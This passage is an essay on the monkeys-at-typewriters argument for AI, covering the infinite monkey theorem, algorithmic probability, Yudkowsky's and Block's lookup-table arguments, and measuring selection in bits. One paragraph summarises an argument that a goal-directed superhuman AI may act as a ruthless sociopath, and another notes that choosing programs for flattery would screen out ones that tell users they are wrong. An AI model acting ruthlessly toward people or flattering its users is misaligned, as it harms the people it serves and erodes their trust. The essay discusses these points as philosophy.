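# The monkeys-at-typewriters argument for AI and the problem of selecting the right program

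## Random typing, programs and the claim that one of them would be intelligent

According to the monkeys-at-typewriters argument, artificial intelligence could come about without an intelligent designer. A monkey that strikes keys at random for long enough will type any given text. A computer program is a text, so if any program is intelligent, the monkey will eventually type it, without understanding it. The usual objection is that the monkey will also have typed an enormous amount of rubbish, so someone must pick out the intelligent program, and the intelligence comes from whoever picks it.

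The dispute concerns two jobs that are easy to confuse. One is producing candidates, and whatever does this (a monkey, a tossed coin, a program) is the generator. The other is choosing among the candidates, and a person who does this by judgement is a picker. The argument starts from a sound mathematical result about generators that is older than the electronic computer.

### The infinite monkey theorem

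Suppose that a monkey types forever, striking each key with equal probability and independently of earlier keystrokes. According to the infinite monkey theorem, it will almost surely produce any given finite text. "Almost surely" means with probability 1. The monkey could type only the letter G forever, but the probability of that is zero.

The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that a single attempt yields the target text. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

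1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has the same nonzero chance of success, the chance of at least one success approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. *Infinity in computable probability* (McKubre-Jordens and Wilson, 2011) uses the example of typing "banana" on a keyboard of 64 characters. The chance of typing it in one attempt is 1/64^6, or about one in 69 billion. After a million attempts, the chance of success is still negligible. It is about 14 percent after 10 billion attempts and 77 percent after 100 billion. After a trillion, the chance of failure is about one in two million. These chances are the same whether one monkey makes all the attempts or many monkeys make one each.

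The monkey in this argument stands for a random source, but real monkeys are poor random sources. When a project at Plymouth University gave six macaques a keyboard for a month, they produced five pages consisting mostly of the letter S, and the lead male began hitting the keyboard with a stone.

### What finite monkeys can do

Typing a given text of L characters at random on a keyboard of K keys takes about K^L keystrokes on average, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the text. Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, worked out what this means when the time available is finite. They assumed a steady population of 200,000 chimpanzees, each pressing one key a second on a 30-key keyboard for a working life of a billion seconds (a little over 30 years), with typing continuing until the heat death of the universe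 about 10^100 years from now.

| Target | Expected keystrokes | Chance within one chimpanzee's life | Chance before heat death |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10^10 | about 5% | nearly 1 |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10^33 | 10^-25 | nearly 1 |
| *Curious George* (about 1,800 words) | 10^15,155 | 10^-15,146 | 6.4 × 10^-15,043 |
| Shakespeare's works | 10^7,448,366 | 10^-7,448,357 | 6.4 × 10^-7,448,254 |

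Given the rest of time, chimpanzees typing at random could realistically produce a short sentence but not a children's picture book. No increase in typing speed or in the number of chimpanzees would noticeably reduce an exponent of fifteen thousand.

Kontoyiannis (2025), in *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, imagines an "educated" monkey that still types at random but produces only statistically typical English. The calculation uses the entropy rate of English, which is the average amount of information in each character. With 27 equally likely keys, each character carries about 4.75 bits. Kontoyiannis estimates 0.863 bits for real English, where most letters are partly predictable from the preceding text. There are therefore only about 2^(0.863L) typical texts of L characters, compared with 27^L possible strings. The educated monkey takes about three hours to type "To be or not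 to be", while an ordinary one takes 4.2 × 10^17 years. But the number of typical texts still grows exponentially with length, so the whole of *Hamlet* takes the educated monkey 10^42,277 years, compared with 10^232,784 for the ordinary one. Kontoyiannis calls both times hopeless.

### Borel, Eddington and Borges

The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the monkeys in *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité* (1913), an article on the physics that explains heat and pressure by the chance motions of molecules. He imagined a million monkeys typing ten hours a day under foremen who cannot read. *Wilder Smith fantasies about Huxley*, published by the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, prints the French beside a translation. In that translation, the "illiterate overseers gather the blackened pages and bind them into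 volumes", and after a year the volumes contain exact copies of the books in the world's richest libraries. The foremen collect every page without judging it, and they don't need to read because Borel's story is only about whether the copies would exist.

Borel used the monkeys to show the limits of chance, although readers often take the passage as a celebration of what chance can do. *The emergence of French statistics* (2009), a study of how mathematics entered French statistics, treats them as an illustration of the principle, which Borel later called the unique law of randomness, that events of minute probability are impossible for practical purposes. The physicist Arthur Eddington used the image for the same purpose in the late 1920s. He allowed that an army of monkeys might write all the books in the British Museum, and said this was still more likely than the molecules of a gas all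 gathering in one half of their vessel. A few years later the astronomer James Jeans credited the monkeys to "Huxley", and later writers placed them in Thomas Henry Huxley's 1860 debate on evolution at Oxford, although NCSE notes that typewriters were not in commercial production at that time.

In his essay "The Total Library" (1939), the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges traced the idea back through Swift and Pascal to Cicero and Aristotle, and remarked that, strictly speaking, one immortal monkey would be enough. He then described the resulting library. It would hold everything, including the detailed history of the future, but with millions of pages of babble for every sensible line, so generations of people could walk past the shelves without finding one tolerable page.

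### Seating the monkey at a computer

The theorem applies to any finite text, including a program. A computer stores a program as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and 2^n of n bits. Most of these do nothing useful on any given machine, but the strings of n bits include every program that fits into n bits.

A string counts as a program only relative to a machine that runs it. The standard choice is a universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine when given a description of it. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1936. Computer scientists call a programming language Turing complete if it can simulate a universal machine, and *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) explains that such a language can implement any algorithm. Common programming languages are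 Turing complete if one ignores limits on memory. The argument therefore doesn't require special hardware. If some computation is intelligent, then some string makes a universal machine carry it out.

Now give the monkey a keyboard with two keys, 0 and 1, and connect it to a universal machine. The chance that the first L keystrokes spell out a given program of L bits is one half multiplied by itself L times, or 2^-L. (For the bookkeeping to come out right, no valid program may be the beginning of another. Otherwise the machine could not tell where a program ended.)

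Replacing the typewriter with a computer greatly improves the odds of producing some outputs. A monkey with ten digit keys will type the first million digits of pi with probability 10^-1,000,000. But a short program can compute those digits because they follow a rule. If a 1,000-bit program prints them, the monkey at the computer will type it with probability 2^-1000, or about 10^-301. That length is realistic. Zenil (2013), in *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation*, cites a 158-character C program that prints the first 2,400 digits. On a 50-key keyboard, that program is equivalent to about 890 bits, and the probability of typing it is 1/50^158, compared with 1/50^2400 for typing the digits themselves.

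The general form of this observation is algorithmic probability, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The algorithmic probability of an output x is the chance that a universal machine prints x when given random bits as its program. It is the sum of 2^-L over all programs that print x, where L is the length of each program. Short programs dominate the sum. By the coding theorem, the algorithmic probability of x is 2^-K(x), up to a constant factor that depends on the machine, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. According to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Infinite Monkey Theorem*, the less random an object is, the more often random programs will produce it.

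For most target strings, the computer is no help. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so they can print fewer than 2^k different strings. Therefore, at any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The digits of pi are a rare exception. The argument for AI works only if intelligent behaviour is another, so that a comparatively small program generates an enormous range of sensible responses and the monkey has to type only the program.

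The chance of typing an intelligent program at random depends almost entirely on the length of the shortest one, which nobody knows. On Woodcock and Falletta's 30-key keyboard, Shakespeare's works come to roughly 25 million bits, or three megabytes, so an intelligent program of that size would be about as hard to type by chance. Current language models are far larger. Mistral 7B, the model behind the entropy figure that Kontoyiannis uses, consists of some seven billion numbers. At sixteen bits each, the chance of typing them is one in a number with more than 30 billion digits. A much shorter program might behave just as well, so this figure is only an upper bound on the difficulty.

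### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the argument for AI can take a precise form.

1. Some finite program is intelligent. Run on a universal machine, it would do the things for which we call people intelligent.
2. Random typing that never stops will, with probability 1, produce every finite program.
3. Random typing takes no intelligence.
4. Therefore, means that have no intelligence can produce an intelligent program.

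The conclusion follows from the premises. The premises differ a good deal in what supports them.

Random typing produces every program by the infinite monkey theorem, given the idealisations already described of independent keystrokes and no deadline. It is hard to deny that this takes no intelligence, particularly if a coin replaces the monkey. Somebody had to design the computer, but the same computer runs every program, good or bad, and its designer need not have known which strings would turn out to be intelligent.

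The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that some finite program is intelligent, and random typing does nothing to support that claim. Someone who holds that thought requires more than computation will reject it, while someone who accepts it already believes that artificial intelligence is possible. The argument is therefore a poor way to persuade a sceptic that a machine could think. It can, however, answer a narrower doubt about whether an intelligent thing could have an origin with no intelligence in it. If intelligent programs are possible, the theorem shows that random typing could produce one.

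### Existing, being typed and being found

In conversation, people making this argument tend to shift between three claims that need very different support: that an intelligent program exists, that the monkeys type it, and that somebody can find it.

The existence claim is about the space of strings. If an intelligent program has L bits, it is one of the 2^L strings of that length, just as a particular number is one of the numbers below a trillion. This is true without any typing or chance. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby remarked that random sequences contain all answers, but so does a list in alphabetical order. A machine that counts through the strings (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and so on) will have written every program of up to L bits after 2^(L+1) − 2 strings. It is certain to do this, whereas monkeys typing at random would eventually do it only with probability 1.

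Whether the monkeys type the program depends on their resources. With endless time, they would. Woodcock and Falletta's chimpanzees would make about 6 × 10^112 keystrokes before the heat death of the universe, enough to make a given program likely to turn up if it is no longer than about 375 bits, or fewer than fifty characters of ordinary code. The 1,000-bit program for pi would require about 10^188 times as many keystrokes. This rules out the monkeys as a method, though it doesn't refute the argument as a claim about what is possible in principle. Anyone who hopes to get a program from a random generator will need some way of keeping partial successes, as in Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program, or a generator much better than a monkey.

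Even if some monkey types the right text, someone still has to find it, and more typing does not help with that. McKubre-Jordens and Wilson consider an infinite collection of monkeys, each with its own preferences among the keys. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) summarises their theorem as showing that these preferences can be arranged so that it is impossible, classically speaking, that no monkey reproduces Shakespeare, while the chance of finding the monkey that does so is as small as one likes. The theorem belongs to a constructive kind of mathematics, which works only with computable objects, and it relies on a deliberately contrived set of monkeys. It does not carry over to the fair keyboard, where the difficulty is the more ordinary one of telling pages apart in an immense pile.

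That need is greater for programs than for plays. A person searching the pile for *Hamlet* can compare each string with a copy of the play, but nobody has a copy of the intelligent program. The searcher has at best a description of what the program should do, and must work out whether each string does it. Borel's foremen could not make either check. They would bind the intelligent program into a volume along with everything else. The argument's conclusion would be true of the resulting library, but its four steps do not include finding the program there.

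## Why picking the winner by hand seems to supply the intelligence

For the monkeys to be useful, someone who can read a program and tell whether it is any good would have to replace Borel's foremen. The usual objection is that all the intelligence comes from that person.

### The objection in four steps

Set out in full, the objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The right program is useless until someone picks it out of the rubbish.
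2. Recognising the right program takes intelligence.
3. The explanation of an improbable result is the step that made it probable.
4. Therefore, the program's intelligence comes from the picker.

The "right program" here is one that does what its users want in every case that matters, including the cases they never tested.

The first premise is true because the pile contains every possible program. An engineer can't learn from a library of all possible texts whether a bridge will hold, because the library contains a calculation showing that it will and another, just as neat, showing that it won't. The pile is no more useful to someone who needs a program that works.

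W. Ross Ashby makes a strong case for the second premise, although he was defending intelligent machines. His *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) stressed how easy it is to produce answers. A child might doodle cos²x + sin²x = 1, which takes 73 binary digits in a suitable code. If one reads each molecule's turns to the left or right as 0s and 1s, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. Ashby wrote that the doodle doesn't make the child a mathematician, because the child will doodle the same equation with a 2 at the end just as readily. A child who learns some mathematics writes fewer equations, because the false versions stop appearing. Ashby thought that people wrongly admire genius for generating ideas, which is easy, when the remarkable part is "the discrimination with which the possibilities are winnowed".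 If he was right, whoever winnows the monkeys' output does the part of the work that takes intelligence.

The third premise is common sense. If a visitor opens a safe on the first try, and the lock has a million possible combinations, the visitor probably knew the number. The fact that the dial can show every combination doesn't explain how the visitor picked the right one.

### Yudkowsky's bin of lookup tables

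The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this piece of common sense into a method in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), a blog post about consciousness. A GLUT is a giant lookup table. A lookup table is a program that stores an answer for every possible input and works nothing out. GAZP stands for Yudkowsky's "generalized anti-zombie principle", the idea that if one traces talk about consciousness back far enough, one generally finds something conscious. (A zombie, in philosophy, is a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience.)

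Yudkowsky considers a human body with a table in its skull instead of a brain. The table lists every possible sequence of sense impressions, together with the movements that a particular person would make in response. Yudkowsky sets aside the problem that this table could not fit in the universe. Even a table that covered only conversations of twenty remarks, each of ten words from the 850-word vocabulary of Basic English, would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries. The body writes philosophy papers about consciousness, although all that happens in its skull is retrieval from the table, and Yudkowsky asks whether it is a zombie.

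Yudkowsky approaches the question with a rule he calls Follow-The-Improbability. It resembles a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played as a boy with his father, in which they traced where a toy's energy came from. The toy moves because someone wound the spring, that person had the strength to wind it because they had eaten, and the food grew because the sun was shining. Yudkowsky traces improbability instead. A table that matches a human brain is extraordinarily improbable, so he asks where it came from.

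Presumably someone computed the table from a description of a brain. If so, a conscious process worked out the philosophy papers in advance, and the table passes them on as a phone passes on a caller's words.

The philosopher who proposed the thought experiment now says instead that a random process generated the table. Yudkowsky replies that this amounts to writing out every possible table of that size, putting them all in a bin, and somehow pulling out one that behaves like a human being. If the table is picked by design, then whatever guides the choice is probably conscious, and the table still only relays that consciousness, as a phone relays a voice, with one more link in between. Yudkowsky concludes that "the consciousness was in whatever pointed to one particular already-manufactured lookup table", not in the table or the factory that made all the tables.

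The philosopher's only remaining option is to stipulate that nothing guides the hand and that it draws the humanlike table by pure chance. Yudkowsky answers that the intelligence then comes from the philosopher, who has specified this draw out of all the possible ones. The listeners contribute too, because they use their own brains to imagine the table's replies.

This last step is weaker than the others. The philosopher's stipulation explains why we are discussing this table rather than one that makes the body twitch, but it doesn't explain anything that happens inside the story. Similarly, a novelist can decide that a character wins the lottery, but within the novel the win is still luck. The philosopher also hasn't filled in any of the table's entries, only described it as "a table that behaves like a person."

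The step does contain a good warning for anyone who uses the monkeys-at-typewriters argument. The phrase "now take the monkey that typed the intelligent program" is easy to say, but it only describes the program and doesn't give the speaker one to run.

Yudkowsky also considers what would follow if someone drew a humanlike table by chance. He thinks it would not be conscious, because consciousness must involve more than inputs and outputs. This reason concerns how the table works, so it would apply equally to a table with a different history. One commenter on the post asked whether consciousness is supposed to depend on how something was created, even when the results are physically identical. Yudkowsky's view of the lucky table doesn't imply that it does.

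### What carries over from consciousness to intelligence

The rule carries over unchanged because it requires an explanation of why this table turned up and not another. At the end of his post, Yudkowsky applies it to people who expect an arbitrarily generated AI to be moral. Unless they can say how someone chose its design from the huge space of possible designs, they haven't explained where its improbable good behaviour comes from.

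Yudkowsky's claim about the hand is harder to apply to intelligence. The second premise of the objection is the corresponding claim, that a hand which reliably pulls out intelligent programs must itself be intelligent. Yudkowsky gives no argument for this premise, and it is less plausible than his original claim. Nobody can observe consciousness from outside, so it is natural to think that only something with inside knowledge of it could find a table that produces convincing talk about it. But much of what people mean by intelligence shows in performance, such as winning at chess, and a device might detect that without being intelligent itself.

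A recent use of the rule shows that the explanation for an improbable success need not be a person who chose it. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, considers an AI that could found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific paradigms. An AI that chose its actions at random would be astronomically unlikely to do either, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is that the AI has learned to imitate skilled humans, in which case the explanation leads back to human minds, as with Yudkowsky's phone. The other is that the AI has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. People designed the search, but nobody chose the individual actions. Whether the designers should still get the credit is a further dispute, since the rule implies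 only that the AI's success has some explanation.

### If every table gets built

Yudkowsky's story has one table in one skull. Suppose instead that a factory builds every possible table and puts each in its own body. Some of the bodies will then behave like people. This isn't improbable, because every table is included, and nobody had to pick the right one. Similarly, a computer with unlimited time and memory could run every program in the monkeys' pile, a few steps of each in turn, and the intelligent ones would run along with the rest.

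This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an intelligent program cannot exist or run unless an intelligence has selected it. But someone who wants one of the sensible bodies for company still has to find it, and a body picked at random from the factory would almost certainly twitch or babble. Similarly, selling every possible lottery ticket guarantees that there is a winner, but a journalist who wants to interview the winner needs someone to check the numbers.

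Waiting for the intelligent program to identify itself would not work. A program can print "I am the one you are looking for" because it has understood the situation, or because it consists of an instruction to print those words. Monkeys at a computer type short programs far more often than long ones, so nearly all such messages would come from programs that do nothing but print them.

Only the program itself needs no picker. If an intelligent program in the full set wondered why it was not rubbish, it could reason that a rubbish program would be unable to wonder. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used this kind of reasoning, which cosmologists call anthropic, to suggest that a lucky draw might be less of a problem than it looks. People outside the set cannot use that answer, so for them the first premise still holds as a claim about what it takes to use a program.

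### Four pickers

Whether recognising the right program takes intelligence depends on what information the picker has. In a simplified example, each sheet in a bin answers the same twenty cryptic crossword clues. Every clue has ten candidate words, one of them correct, and the bin contains one sheet for every combination, so only one of the 10^20 sheets has all twenty answers right. Someone has also stamped a greeting on each sheet at random, and one greeting in ten is flattering. Four people with unlimited patience go through the sheets in random order, and each keeps one.

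| Picker | Keeps the first sheet for which | Chance of keeping the right sheet | What the choice explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the answer key | the answers match the key | 1 | why the sheet agrees with the key |
| Can recognise a good answer but not find one | every answer fits its clue | close to 1 | why the answers are right |
| Tosses a coin | the coin lands heads | 1 in 10^20 | nothing |
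| Wants flattery | the greeting is flattering | 1 in 10^20 | why the greeting is flattering |

The picker with the answer key only has to match one row of letters against another and needn't understand the clues or even know English, so the second premise is false of this person. A defender of the objection can reply that the intelligence belongs to whoever compiled the key, just as Yudkowsky looks past the table to the hand. The reply is fair, but it shows that the picker may not be the person who deserves the credit. The search is also pointless here, because a key with all twenty answers is already the right sheet.

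The objection is most plausible when the picker can't solve the clues but can see why an answer is right once it is on the page. This can happen because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The right sheet turns up because the picker uses judgement, but the answers on it came from the bin, and the picker could not have supplied them.

A program may be far more capable than the person who picks it. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calls it a fallacy that an algorithm can reflect only the mental states of its programmers. A program can play a game much better than the person who wrote it. If it detects a forced win too deep for the programmer to see, the programmer never had that thought. Likewise, a mediocre chess player could let the monkeys' chess programs play one another, keep the winner, and be unable to follow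 its moves.

McDermott also points out that the possible tables include one that answers any mathematical conjecture of reasonable length with a proof or a counterexample. A mathematician who drew this table from the bin could check its proofs even if she could not have thought of any of them. Her checking would explain why she kept this table rather than one of the countless tables that print nonsense, but it would be odd to say that her intelligence had produced the proofs.

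The coin-tosser goes through the pile by hand and comes away with a single sheet, just as the holder of the answer key does, but uses no judgement. If the sheet happens to be right, no step made that probable, so there is nobody to credit with the intelligence. Picking by hand therefore supplies intelligence only if the choice depends in some way on whether the candidate is right.

Someone who stops at the first sheet with a flattering stamp does exercise judgement, but the chance that all twenty answers are right is no better than with the coin, because the stamps have nothing to do with the clues. The picker's choice explains only the feature the picker was choosing for. Yudkowsky makes a related point about a hypothetical program that talks about consciousness without being conscious. He argues that it sounds human because its author wrote it to sound human.

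With real programs, a picker who likes flattery may do worse than one who flips a coin. If the right program would sometimes tell its users that they are wrong, a picker who dislikes hearing that will reject it every time it comes up.

### Block's machine and whose intelligence it shows

The objection's conclusion is that the program's intelligence comes from the picker. This could mean that the picker's choice explains how anyone came to have the program, or that the program has no intelligence of its own and only displays the picker's. The premises support the first claim, at least for a picker whose judgement is reliable. The second claim is much stronger, and the best example supporting it is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined.

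*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" Block means the possession of thought or reason, not how clever one person is compared with another. He uses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of different strings of sentences that someone could type in that time is enormous but finite. Block imagines a very large, well-funded team that lists all the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. To keep the personality consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

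The machine then needs only a simple search. The judge types sentence A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can continue this way for the whole hour and make sense throughout.

Block roughly estimates that there are 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. This doesn't affect his argument, which only requires the machine to be logically possible. He concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers.

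The programmers in this story start with the set of all typable strings, which is what tireless monkeys would produce, and pick out the sensible conversations. The resulting program behaves intelligently, but the intelligence seems to be entirely the programmers'. If every selected program were like this one, the strong reading of the objection would be correct.

Block anticipated and rejected the objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to the people who built it. If engineers ever make an intelligent machine, he wrote, they will presumably give it mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence will then be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even if skilful parents did much to produce it. The table is different because someone thought of each reply beforehand, so if it prints a clever pun, the programmers can say which of them came up with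 it.

He compares the table to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones is copying each grandmaster's moves and using them in his own game against the other, so his play is no evidence that he is any good at chess.

In a footnote, Block says the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is so elementary, not because of where its replies came from. It matches strings and prints the next line. A machine of the same kind that came into being through a cosmic accident would have no programmers to echo, but it would be just as unintelligent for the same reason.

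The footnote matters for the monkeys argument. Suppose a monkey types Block's table, including the pun, and a person picks it out of the pile. Nobody thought of the pun; the picker only found it funny. By Block's standard the table is still no more intelligent than a toaster, but the picker isn't the reason. Now suppose the monkey types a program that learns and solves problems, and the same person picks it out of the same pile. By Block's standard, this program could be intelligent. Since the picking is the same in both cases, it can't determine whether the program has any intelligence of its own.

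Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processes. McDermott rejects Block's conclusion. He supposes that there is a working computer model of Aunt Bertha and rewrites it using the kind of steps that software tools perform routinely. One such step, loop unrolling, replaces an instruction to repeat something with the repeated instructions written out in sequence. Because the conversation has a time limit, enough of these steps turn the model into a table. Each step preserves the program's behaviour and takes no thought to carry out. McDermott can find no point at which an intelligent program would stop being intelligent, so he concludes that the table has whatever mental states the model had.

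That argument works only if small changes to a program's workings cannot add up to the loss of its intelligence. Someone who agrees with Block can reply that stored answers gradually replace the working-out, even if no single step removes it. But this disagreement is about what happens inside the program when it runs, and the picker has no part in that.

### Is the program intelligent, and what explains our having it?

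Picking a program does not change it. The chosen program is the same string of bits it was before anyone picked it, and it will do the same things on the same machine. If it is intelligent when it runs, it would also have been intelligent if someone had run it by mistake.

Some properties do depend on history, however. Answering a question about the infinite monkeys on a philosophy website, Meskin argued that they could type the text of Shakespeare's plays but could not produce the plays, because a work of literature requires intentions, which the monkeys lack (Velleman and Meskin 2005). If someone other than Dickens happened to write a word-for-word duplicate of *Bleak House*, it would not be *Bleak House*. If intelligence were like authorship, a monkey's program might exactly duplicate an intelligent program without being intelligent.

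The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that thought depends on history. He imagined Swampman, an exact double of himself that forms by chance in a swamp, and denied that it would have any thoughts, because its words would have no history of contact with the things they seem to be about. Many people find that hard to believe of a creature that could hold Davidson's side of a conversation. Even if he was right, the person who picks a program out of a pile would not be the source of its thoughts, because picking it would not give it the missing history.

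People who ask whether a program is intelligent usually want to know what it can do and how it does it, including whether it can handle a problem that nobody prepared it for. The answer depends on what the program is like now, so they can find it by examining and testing the program. Why this program is running, when almost all the others in the pile are worthless, is a separate question. Answering it requires finding out who or what chose the program, from how many candidates, and on what grounds.

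McDermott's discussion of lookup tables shows how easy it is to confuse whether a program is intelligent with who deserves credit for its replies. He allows that a table compiled mechanically from a model of Aunt Bertha may be intelligent. But he disqualifies from the Turing test any table that a team of actors has filled in by acting out all the possible conversations, because the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay. Yet the two tables could have identical entries, and it would be strange if only one of them could think. The ban on the actors' table makes more sense as a ruling about credit, because the actors' thinking explains why the table's replies are good, so the judge would be testing the actors.

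The premises of the objection to the monkeys-at-typewriters argument concern how someone comes to have a good program, and the objection is persuasive on that subject. But it gives no reason to think that a program that solves problems by working them out would be less intelligent because someone found it among the monkeys' output.

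## Measuring a selection in bits

If a picker's choice explains how anyone came to have a good program, we can use information theory to measure the choice's contribution in bits.

Suppose that a bin holds 1,024 programs, exactly one of them is right, and nothing favours any of them in advance. A picker could find the right one by halving the bin ten times and keeping the correct half each time, which leaves 512 programs, then 256, and so on down to one. Each halving is worth one bit, so the whole choice is worth ten. In general, a choice that narrows N equally likely candidates to M acceptable ones is worth

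log2(N/M)

bits of selection. If four of the 1,024 programs would do, eight bits are enough. If half of them would do, one bit is enough, and if they all would, there is nothing to choose. Bits from successive choices add up. An assistant who cuts the bin from 1,024 programs to 32 contributes five bits, and a second assistant who finds the right one among the 32 contributes another five.

Singling out a particular 1,000-bit program takes 1,000 bits of selection. If the machine reads only the first 600 bits, however, 2^400 different strings do the same job, and 600 bits of selection are enough.

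### How much one person can pick by hand

A person who inspects one program a second for 80 years, without sleeping, sees about 2.5 billion programs. Choosing the best one is a selection of about 31 bits. Good judgement cannot raise this figure, because it helps the person recognise the right program but doesn't make that program more likely to appear.

A more realistic picker might spend a minute on each program and work eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years. That comes to 4.8 million programs, or about 22 bits. If eight billion people each inspected one program per second for 80 years, together they would reach 64 bits.

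The lifelong picker is therefore 969 bits short of selecting a particular 1,000-bit program. A better generator could supply some of the missing bits. If one in every two billion of its programs were right, the picker could find a right one without further help. A selection procedure, which is a fixed rule that chooses among candidates and involves no judgement while it runs, could supply the others. Speed alone is not enough, because a computer that tests a billion random programs a second for the same 80 years gets only 30 bits further than the person (a billion is about 2^30).

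This limit applies only to people who accept or reject finished programs. On a 50-key keyboard, 1,000 bits is about 177 characters, and a programmer can write that much working code in a morning. She decides on one small piece at a time, and each decision rules out an enormous number of programs, so she doesn't have to look through 2^1000 candidates. Someone who spends a lifetime judging finished programs makes 2.5 billion decisions, but nearly all of them are rejections, and each rejection rules out a single string.

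### Active information and the five-digit lock

The formula log2(N/M) gives the amount of selection a job requires, but not how much of that selection a particular searcher supplied. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, separate the two amounts with three definitions.

- Endogenous information is −log2(p), where p is the chance that a blind search succeeds. It measures how hard the problem is.
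- Exogenous information is −log2(q), where q is the chance of success for a search that uses some knowledge of the problem. It measures how hard the problem still is with that help.
- Active information is the first minus the second, or log2(q/p). It measures how much the help was worth.

Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. It has 100,000 combinations, and the searcher may try eight of them. Guessing blindly, without repeats, succeeds with probability 8/100,000. If the searcher knows that every digit is even, only 5^5 = 3,125 combinations remain, and the probability rises to 8/3,125. The table adds two extreme cases.

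| What the searcher believes | Chance of opening the lock | Remaining difficulty | Active information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digits | 0.00008 | 13.6 bits | 0 |
| All digits are even (true) | 0.00256 | 8.61 bits | 5.00 bits |
| The exact combination (true) | 1 | 0 | 13.6 bits |
| All digits are odd (false) | 0 | infinite | negative, without limit |

The hint about even digits is worth exactly five bits because it halves the possibilities on each of five wheels.

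Active information also gives the right result for the pickers in the crossword example. The coin-tosser selected one sheet out of 10^20, which takes 66 bits. But tossing the coin did not raise the chance that the sheet was right, so q equals p and the active information is zero. For a picker who rejects any program that contradicts its user, active information may be negative.

A generator can supply active information too, as Kontoyiannis's educated monkey does. According to Dembski and Marks, typing letters at their usual English frequencies saves about 0.7 bits per character. But the bias must suit the target. A monkey that makes every tenth letter an E will never type a passage from *Gadsby*, a novel written without the letter E.

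Repeated guessing also contributes bits. When p is tiny, the chance of at least one success in Q blind tries is close to pQ. This is about Q times the chance of success in a single try, so Q blind tries contribute about log2(Q) bits. For the lock, the difficulty is 16.6 bits with one guess and 13.6 bits with eight, a difference of log2(8), or three bits. The lifelong picker's 31 bits come from the same calculation, with Q at 2.5 billion.

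The benefit of extra guesses shrinks quickly. Dembski and Marks point out that 1,024 tries provide only one bit more than 512, and that running 1,024 computers in parallel adds only ten bits.

Dembski and Marks advocate intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. Their paper doesn't mention this view, but according to Felsenstein, in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, Dembski presented it as support for intelligent design. The arithmetic does not depend on it. Active information compares two probabilities, and the comparison comes out the same whether the help came from a designer, a lucky guess or the laws of physics. Felsenstein, who rejects the argument for design, explains the measure simply as how much faster a search is than a monkey with a typewriter. (Dembski and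 Marks's further claim, that the "search for a search" is at least as hard as the original search, needs a separate argument.)

### Yudkowsky's optimization power

Yudkowsky counts bits in much the same way in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks all possible outcomes by how much an agent wants them, then divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one by the total number. The result is the chance that a random choice would have done at least as well. Optimization power is log2 of the reciprocal of that chance. If a picker takes the fourth-best of 1,024 programs, four programs are at least that good, so the choice has an optimization power of log2(1,024/4), or eight bits.

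This is log2(N/M) again, but the outcome now determines M, so nobody has to decide beforehand which programs are acceptable. However, luck can raise the score. If someone tossing coins happens to pick the best of the 1,024 programs, the outcome scores ten bits on Yudkowsky's measure, although the active information of coin-tossing is zero.

Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that something was aiming at the outcome, since the outcome would be surprising otherwise. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out a gap in this inference. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though chance produces such an outcome only once in 1,024 tries. The inference therefore depends on how likely the outcome is with an optimizer as well as without one.

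The measure also requires knowing what the agent wanted, since any sequence of thirty coin tosses is the best possible outcome for someone who wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a wish to someone is worthwhile only if it shortens the whole description of events, counting the words needed to describe the wish. A person who pulls a string out of the monkeys' pile and then announces that it was the one they wanted fails this test, because the announcement is as long as the string.

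The number of bits also depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several proposed measures, calls this baseline the default distribution, meaning what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A particular working program of 1,000 bits represents 1,000 bits of selection compared with a monkey's typing, but might represent only two or three compared with a good programmer's first drafts.

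### Why bits are not intelligence

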